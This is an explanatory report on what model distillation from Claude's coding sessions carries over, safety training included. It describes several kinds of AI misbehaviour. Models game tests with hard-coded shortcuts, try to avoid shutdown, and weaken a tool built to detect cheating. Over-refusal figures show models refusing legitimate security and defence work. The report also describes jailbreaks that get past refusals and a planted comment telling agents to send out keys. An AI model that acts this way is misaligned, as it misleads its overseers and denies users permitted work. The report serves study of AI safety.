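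*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) is more encouraging for providers. It describes a defence that takes less compute and changes the style of the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on that reasoning still performs worse on GSM8K, even after an older paraphrasing program rewrites the text. That rules out one simple countermeasure, but a company that trains its own coding models has much better tools for cleaning data.

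Anthropic appears to have used a form of this defence in Claude Code, its command-line tool. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of the tool's source code, which showed that Anthropic's system silently added fake tool definitions to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. The fake definitions were added only to Claude Code sessions, so they wouldn't affect a session recorded in Cursor.

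The measured results come from mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through oddly written reasoning. A coding agent has less freedom, because each command has to run and each edit has to fit the codebase. A provider that made its model's edits even slightly worse would also risk losing customers to a competitor.

A tool company is better placed than most to get around changes a provider makes to its model's output. It knows which edits developers kept and which they threw away, so it can select the good ones without knowing how the provider altered the rest. If it rebuilds the task as a training environment, it can discard the provider's output, including any watermark.

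## Why safety training can be lost in copying

A model trained on Claude's outputs can learn much of Claude's skill without learning its caution. In February 2026, Anthropic predicted that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". By September, it wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to such models, which is a claim about copying itself. In October, it objected to developers' choices, saying they had in practice released distilled models without proportionally robust safeguards.

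Safety could be lost in copying in four ways. Protections outside the model aren't copied to the student, coding sessions contain few refusals, further training can weaken the student's existing refusals, and skill may spread to dangerous subjects more easily than caution does. Experiments give good evidence that further training weakens refusals, but it is much harder to show that copying Claude made any particular commercial model less safe.

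### Safeguards outside the model

Much of what stops people from misusing Claude is separate from the model. Anthropic runs classifiers that block some requests and answers, checks accounts and investigates suspicious activity. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, calls protections like these classifiers "system-level safeguards". Safety training is a model-level safeguard, because it changes how the model responds.

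Session records don't contain the system-level safeguards, so even a perfect copy of Claude would lack them. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A company that had recorded the exchange would have the request and perhaps a notice that Claude couldn't answer, but not the classifier or the investigation that followed, after which Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

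Another case in the same Anthropic report suggests that much of the protection comes from classifiers outside the model. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weaker models, because the classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic would need the classifiers less if the stronger models reliably refused on their own.

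A tool company can build replacement safeguards if it runs the student model on its own servers. Cursor, for example, could put a classifier in front of Composer. But if a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model without those safeguards.

### Few refusals to learn from

Claude's own refusals do appear in session records, so a student could learn from them. But developers rarely ask a coding tool for anything that Claude would refuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude refuses something in one session out of 5,000. A company with 200,000 sessions would then have

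$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 40$$

sessions with a refusal. The company next keeps only the sessions that seem to have gone well. Say that half of the ordinary sessions pass, but only one in ten of those with a refusal, since a refusal produces no code and tends to annoy people. That leaves 4 refusals in about 100,000 sessions.

The imbalance is even larger when measured in tokens. If a refusal takes 100 tokens and Claude wrote 12,000 tokens in each session, as it did in the shop session, the four refusals make up 400 of the 1.2 billion tokens that the student learns to write, or one in 3 million.

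The refusals that remain after filtering may also be unrepresentative. Many would come from sessions in which Claude refused at first and then helped, perhaps because the developer explained that they owned the server they wanted to attack. Such sessions could teach the student model when to help after first refusing, but they contain no examples of Claude continuing to refuse.

A company may not even want the refusals. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for security help with 430 vulnerable programs. The requests ranged from explaining a flaw to building a working attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

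Refusals like these can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open models. A tool company could reasonably see many of its recorded refusals as mistakes.

A lack of refusals in the training sessions doesn't by itself remove the caution a student model already has, though. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 started with whatever caution Moonshot had given that model. Training on sessions without refusals wouldn't add Claude's caution, but the student would become less safe than its base model only if the training also weakened the caution it started with.

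### Harmless training can weaken existing refusals

A small test from March 2026 seems to show a model losing safety training in this way. AI Productivity's *Distilled AI Models Can Lose Safety Training While Keeping Capabilities* reports that Joe Rork compared crow-9b, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs, with the Qwen model it was built from. He asked both for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and then pressed them twice more. Qwen refused each time, but crow-9b partly complied at first and had written working code by the third request. Three prompts to one pair of models is weak evidence, and the test doesn't show that Claude's outputs caused the difference, because fine-tuning on other text might have had the same effect.

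Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) also cites work from 2024 in which training on mathematics and medical knowledge made models more harmful. Later work by Qi and colleagues drew attention to the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals typically begin with stock phrases such as "I cannot", and how an answer begins strongly influences whether the rest is safe.

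This could explain why harmless coding sessions do damage. Nearly every reply in a successful session opens with an explanation or a tool call, so training makes those openings more likely. Let $p$ be the chance that a model opens its reply to some request with a refusal, and suppose that training pushes every request towards action by the same amount $s$. The new chance of a refusal is

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - s\right)$$

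where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the preference loss. With $s = 3$, a harmful request that the model used to refuse 90% of the time now gets a refusal only 31% of the time. For an ordinary request with a 0.1% chance of refusal, the same push lowers the chance to 0.005%, which nobody would notice. Real training doesn't push every request equally. Still, a model could lose most of its refusals this way without any visible change in everyday work.

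Hahm and colleagues tested the effect on agents. They fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of agents solving problems with code, then gave them harmful coding tasks from a test called RedCode-Exec:

| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
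| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after training and refused fewer. Most had refused few before training, so refusals often had little room to fall. Some of the increase in completed tasks may come from greater skill, because a model can attempt a harmful task and fail. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell by only 3 points, while its success on a separate set of harmless tasks rose from 41.1% to 70.2%. Llama's success on those harmless tasks stayed at 71.8%, so its increase is more likely due to weaker caution.

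The researchers ran a similar experiment with agents that use websites. After training, Qwen refused harmful tasks more often, 12.7% of the time instead of 3.2%, but it also completed four times as many of them. A company that checked only the refusal rate would have concluded that its model had become safer.

Hahm and colleagues also looked at the opening words of the model's responses. Before training, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot", and 86% of those in the coding test began with "I can't". After training, the model gave much higher probability to openings that carried out the task. When the researchers forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, whereas it had refused none without the forced opening.

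The trick worked less well for the coding agent. Its refusals rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and its success on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. The first few tokens therefore seem to explain less of the coding agent's behavior than of the web agent's.

More recent studies also report that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training two small open models on GSM8K's mathematics problems substantially weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that makes it refuse harmful requests. If only that mechanism is damaged, the model may still recognise harmful requests, which would help explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to restore.

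The choice of harmless examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines whether a model that learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones. Coding sessions could well include such requests. For example, a model that hasn't learned what "kill all the child processes" means may refuse to do it.

It is unclear how far these results apply to Composer or Grok. The open models in the experiments have 2 to 9 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Composer 2 also went through far more reinforcement learning than imitation. The effect doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. A company that trained only on its own engineers' work would run a similar risk, so this is a danger of specialised training in general, including distillation.

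### Skill may spread where caution doesn't

In the session about the shop's discount code, Claude traces a value through unfamiliar code, guesses what is going wrong and tests the guess. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same, so a student might get better at finding security flaws from sessions that never mention them. But refusing is tied to particular kinds of request, so the student's training needs to include some of those requests.

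The gains that Raoof's student made on medical and financial tasks suggest that agent skills can spread in this way.

In its September report, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It says this comes from its own research but, as with its claims about coding, gives no test results.

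*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), which has several Anthropic co-authors, is the closest published support. In one area of hazardous chemistry, open models trained on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between themselves and an unrestricted frontier model. This shows that safeguards on a model's answers don't fully prevent its dangerous knowledge from passing to models trained on those answers. But the researchers were trying to produce that result, and we can't assume that training on customers' coding sessions would have a similar effect.

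Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that there are limits to how much skill a model can gain by copying another. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3, CyberScoop reported. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3 in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best US models, with their external safeguards switched off for the test, reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

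The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples of the hardest techniques. K3 could then have learned to program from Claude without learning those techniques. Zhipu's decision to stop targeting Fable because of Fable's cyber safeguards fits this account, though K3 might be weaker for unrelated reasons.

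The Decoder's explanation is compatible with a weaker version of Anthropic's claim. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which a model with no hacking skill couldn't have done. General coding ability might give a student model some of that skill, while the most difficult attacks require examples that the classifiers block.

### Government tests of allegedly distilled models

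CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in 2025, used public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95% to 100% of these tests, while US models complied in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

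Results for newer models are more mixed. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even with a jailbreak. It also seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models. But it never refused on ten tasks that required building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

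*Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly. But attackers with little skill got past its refusals 98% to 100% of the time, in some cases with a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model. In the test by Saebo and colleagues, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro rarely refused risky requests.

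Anthropic accuses the makers of all these models of distilling Claude. The models clearly have some safety training, since some of them refuse plainly worded requests very reliably. Their refusals fail when the request is disguised or the danger lies in the task itself. This is consistent with refusals that depend on a few opening words, but it could equally mean that the developers only trained the models to refuse obviously harmful requests.

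These results don't isolate the effect of distillation, for several reasons. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM on its own servers without external safeguards, while the closed US models kept the classifiers that ordinary customers face. That is a fair comparison of what the public can use, but it can't separate the effect of missing external safeguards from any weakness in GLM's own training. The US group in the DeepSeek evaluation included gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so external safeguards may not account for the whole gap there.

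It is also uncertain what each model copied, and when. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models before Anthropic first made public accusations. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and the Zhipu campaign Anthropic describes ran for 17 days in June and July, so much of the material it collected may have come too late to affect that model. China denies that its companies have distilled US models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

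Finally, developers decide for themselves which restrictions their models need. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. DeepSeek has been accused of copying Claude without its safeguards, but Anthropic says the company also had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

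Here too, a better test would be to train two copies of the same base model, only one of them on Claude's sessions, and then give both the same safety training.

### What the developer adds

The main reply to Anthropic is that a student model's safety depends on its developer. Copying leaves gaps, but a company can fill them with its own safety training and external safeguards, as it would have to for a model not trained on Claude's outputs.

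Some of the repairs look easy. In the example with four refusals in 100,000 sessions, adding 2,000 well-chosen refusals would raise their share to about one in 50. The company would have to write them itself or get them from a model whose terms allow it. Anthropic's standard terms, read literally, would bar the company from asking Claude for them, even to make a competing model safer.

Another remedy, from Hahm and colleagues, adds a short, automatically written sentence to the start of an agent's replies. The sentence is chosen to preserve harmless work as well as encourage refusals, unlike a blunt "I can't". It raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 44.6% in coding and 68.3% in web use, and reduced performance on harmless tasks by about 1.8%. But this kind of protection works only while the company controls how the model runs.

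Developers who publish their weights therefore have a reason to limit what the model can do in the first place. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story.

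This shows that a company accused of distilling Claude can take safety measures of its own. Filtering differs from safety training, though, because it makes the model less able to attack software and doesn't teach it to refuse. It was also only partly effective, since the filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Unless the filter missed a lot of material, most of the model's hacking skill must have come from its general ability to program.

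## What traits can carry over from the first model to the second

Coding sessions contain few refusals but many examples of careful work. Claude may ask before it deletes data, report that a test still fails, or leave unrelated code alone. A model trained on these sessions could pick up such habits the same way it picks up methods of searching a codebase, because both appear in the text it imitates. No published study seems to have tested this with a model trained on Claude's or GPT's coding sessions. Related experiments suggest that both good and bad habits can carry over when they are visible in the training text, and that traits not visible there carry over much more easily if the two models share a base model.

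### Careful conduct in ordinary sessions

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes student models learning the decision patterns in a teacher's trajectories. Caution can be one of those patterns if it occurs often enough. Suppose Claude asks before a risky command in one session out of 50. A company with 200,000 sessions would have 4,000 examples, or 2,000 if half of those sessions passed its filter. In the earlier example, the same number of sessions left only 4 refusals.

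Some kinds of careful conduct survive filtering better than others:

| Conduct | What it might look like in the shop session | Effect of keeping only successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before a destructive command | Claude asks before clearing the table of used discount codes | Most examples stay, since the work can continue after the answer |
| Reporting failed tests truthfully | Claude writes that two gift-card tests still fail | Examples stay if a fix follows, and disappear if the session ends there |
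| Staying within the task | Claude leaves the untidy delivery code alone | Examples stay |
| Ignoring instructions planted in files | A comment tells AI agents to send out the shop's keys, and Claude carries on with the bug | Examples stay, but few sessions contain such a comment |

If every session in the training set ends with passing tests, the set contains no examples of Claude ending a task by reporting failure. The student model may then learn to report success at the end of a task without learning to check whether the work succeeded.

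Session logs can also make a model look more careful than it is. Some harnesses prompt the developer to approve risky commands, and a tool company's system prompt may tell Claude to ask before running them. A model trained on these sessions would have the same safeguards in the same harness, but might behave differently outside it.

### Tests of copied conduct

The early evidence comes from chat. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers were significantly less toxic than their base models, and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. To measure toxicity, they gave the models text openings from a test set called RealToxicityPrompts and scored the replies for offensive language with an automatic rater, the Perspective API.

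This shows that imitation can pass on some safety behaviour, but the test measured offensive language, not whether a model asks before deleting a database. The students also started from base models with little or no safety training, so they had more to gain than a model such as Kimi K2.5. Their training data came from general chats, where refusals are probably more common than in coding sessions.

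Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, came closer to testing careful conduct. They had two versions of GPT-5.2 enter and update customer records through a web browser. One version received only the task. The other also received safety rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. They then trained a small Llama model to imitate one version or the other on 24 kinds of task, without showing it the rules.

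On new examples of those 24 tasks, the student's actions differed from the careful teacher's 16.5% of the time and from the other teacher's 15.8% of the time. On six unfamiliar kinds of task, the figures were 25.9% and 16.9%. The student therefore carried the basic work over to unfamiliar tasks almost unchanged, but it copied the careful teacher much less accurately on them.

These figures measure whether the student's actions exactly matched the teacher's, not whether they were safe, so a sensible warning in different words would presumably count as an error. The student also had only a billion parameters. Still, the result fits a plausible account of why caution is hard to copy. The command for deleting a file is the same in every project, but whether the deletion is dangerous depends on what the file contains and whether a backup exists.

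Slutzky and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple control problem. Under certain technical conditions, the best safe way of acting can change far more sharply as the task changes than the best way of acting when there are no safety requirements. A student then needs more examples to learn where the changes occur.

A student model can also copy excessive caution from its teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model, the teacher, to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. They then trained a second copy of Llama, the student, on the teacher's work. On tasks where deletion was the right answer, the student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original Llama model.

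### Traits in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that nobody can see in its training data, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student was the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about the animal.

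The researchers then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. In one version of the experiment, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although the student had trained only on numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and a small change $d$ gives the teacher its trait. The student then takes one small training step, $s$, towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs $x$. If training minimises the squared difference between their outputs, then approximately

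$$s = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^{\top} J_x\, d\big], \qquad d \cdot s = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J_x d \rVert^2\big] \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $J_x$ records how much each output for input $x$ changes with each parameter. The product $d \cdot s$ is positive if the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. It is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

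A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start matters. The teacher and student both start with $a = b = 0$. The model's answer to a number question is $a + b$, and its liking for wolves is $b$. Raising the teacher's $b$ to 1 gives it a liking for wolves and also changes its number answer to 1. Training the student only on that number answer moves both of its parameters equally, to $a = b = 0.5$. The student then gives the same number answer as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for wolves.

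Now suppose the student has a different base, in which the number answer is $a - b$. Training it to answer 1 gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, so its liking for wolves falls. The numbers carry a useful signal about wolves only if the two models connect numbers and wolves in similar ways.

Real students learn from sampled text over many steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee they will acquire the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which transfer depended on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Masking those tokens mostly removed the effect.

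The effect can also depend on the training method and the student's standing instructions. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. The wolf result ranged from 1.0% to 50.4% depending on the size of the add-on, and subliminal learning disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. A coding tool might keep those instructions the same, since the student can work in the harness that recorded the sessions.

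### When the base models differ

Several studies support the claim that this kind of transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

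*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill, letter counting. A teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to a set of general instructions. Training a student with the same base model on those answers improved its letter counting, though the student remained far less accurate than the teacher. A Nemotron student, built on a different base, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

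Later work loosens the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many versions of the number experiment with small open models. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, whose training numbers came from a teacher without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
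|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same initial parameters but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both respects | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits transferred between different models too often to be explained by chance, but the effect was usually weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed unusually long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The traits were mostly preferences for animals, and the results may not hold for more complex behaviour or larger models.

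Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. A liking for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. A tool company normally can't get these probabilities from Claude. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, and coding sessions contain prose as well as code.

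Composer 2 has a different base model from Claude. If Cursor had trained it on Claude's sessions, the results so far suggest that Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, would have passed on weakly or not at all. A company therefore can't count on ordinary code to pass on Claude's caution. But a student model with any base can learn visible habits by imitation, such as asking before a deletion.

A tool company has more reason to worry about hidden traits when it trains on sessions run by its own models. For example, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share a base. If Cursor trained one on sessions run by the other, an unwanted trait could carry over even if Cursor removed every visible example of it.

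### A tendency to delete

Dang and colleagues tested this with agents. They trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was correct, then gave it harmless work such as listing directories and writing reports. They discarded any trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a student with the same base model on the rest.

The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation that carried out each model's commands, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original.

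Training changed the student's style as well as passing on the trait. The teacher's plans were very short, so the student learned to commit to an action quickly, which can itself cause destruction. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another student on similarly short plans from the teacher that preferred reversible actions. That student's simulated runs ended in destruction 11.2% of the time, so acting quickly explains only a small part of the increase.

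The filter may even have helped carry the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's trajectories, depending on the run, and the mix of remaining tasks could have contained a signal. When the researchers added a language model to check for destructive intentions, it flagged almost nothing more, and transfer of the trait didn't decrease.

A Qwen student trained on the Llama teacher's trajectories chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials on average, up from 16.2% before training. But its three training runs varied widely (35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%), so this is weak evidence of transfer between different base models. The teacher was also much more biased than a commercial coding model is likely to be. The Llama results do show that checking every training example for dangerous commands isn't enough, so a company should also test the finished student on ambiguous tasks.

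### Shortcuts that pass the tests

Imitation can also spread bad habits that are visible in the code. Suppose a test in the online shop checks that one sample order costs $90 after the discount. Claude could pass the test by fixing the bug, or by adding a line that returns 90 for that order and leaving every other customer with the wrong price.

A filter that checks only the tests keeps both. If Claude passes a share $h$ of its attempts honestly and a share $c$ with a shortcut, the share of shortcuts in the filtered data is

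$$q = \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If Claude solves 300 of 1,000 tasks honestly, passes 30 with a shortcut and fails the rest, keeping only the attempts that pass raises the share of shortcuts from 3% to about 9%. On harder tasks, where Claude solves only 50 honestly and still passes 30 with a shortcut, the share rises to 37.5%. The filter also removes attempts in which Claude tried honestly and admitted failure. A company that selects hard tasks to make its training data more valuable could therefore teach its student model to cheat a good deal.

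Insecure code from the first model might affect more than the second model's programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on insecure code could make a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. The teacher's apparent purpose mattered, because the wider misbehaviour didn't appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

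Taylor, Chua and colleagues found a similar effect with shortcuts in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a task, including code written only to pass its tests. GPT-4.1 then gamed other tasks too, and sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down. Something similar could happen if a company trained its model on sessions in which Claude took shortcuts. However, real sessions would also include honest work, while every example in that dataset was a cheat.

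A student can also learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, without a teacher to copy. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025), a model that learned to cheat on coding tests later tried to weaken a tool for detecting such cheating. Rebuilding old sessions as practice tasks therefore avoids copying Claude's shortcuts, but the student can still find its own.

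*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same kind of task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject. A student that learned to cheat while repairing payment code might therefore be more likely to cheat on other repairs than to give bad advice about payments. The paper also found that misalignment could pass to a student when the teacher only scored the student's own text, so keeping the teacher's text out of the training data doesn't remove the risk.

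A company could catch some shortcuts by running extra tests that the agent never sees, or by checking whether developers later replaced the code. The session record gives the company some chance of catching them, provided it looks beyond the final test result.

### Examples that teach good conduct

Even a perfectly clean set of sessions might teach caution only in familiar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which training data changes a model's conduct more broadly. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

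Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that more often discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%. The AI's actions were good in both datasets, so the explanations seem to have caused most of the further drop.

A quite different dataset, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked even more efficiently. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the trained model made unethical choices 19% of the time.

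Coding sessions look more like the weaker dataset, since they mostly show what Claude did. If Claude asks "Shall I run this migration?", the student is trained on the question but not the reason for it. It could learn more from a message explaining that the migration would erase the used discount codes and that Claude couldn't find a backup. The experiments used explanations written for the user, with Claude's extended reasoning switched off, so a session could contain useful reasons even though Anthropic hides the reasoning trace.

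A company could give sessions with such explanations more weight in training. But in these experiments, Claude helped write the data and was also the model being trained, so a student model with a different base might gain less. Ordinary programming sessions also contain few dilemmas as serious as those in the tests.

Good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misconduct largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those chats substantially reduced the misconduct, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A student model trained on coding sessions would get plenty of practice with tools, but mostly for editing files and running tests. It might learn to ask before deleting a database, but not before sending an email or spending a customer's money.
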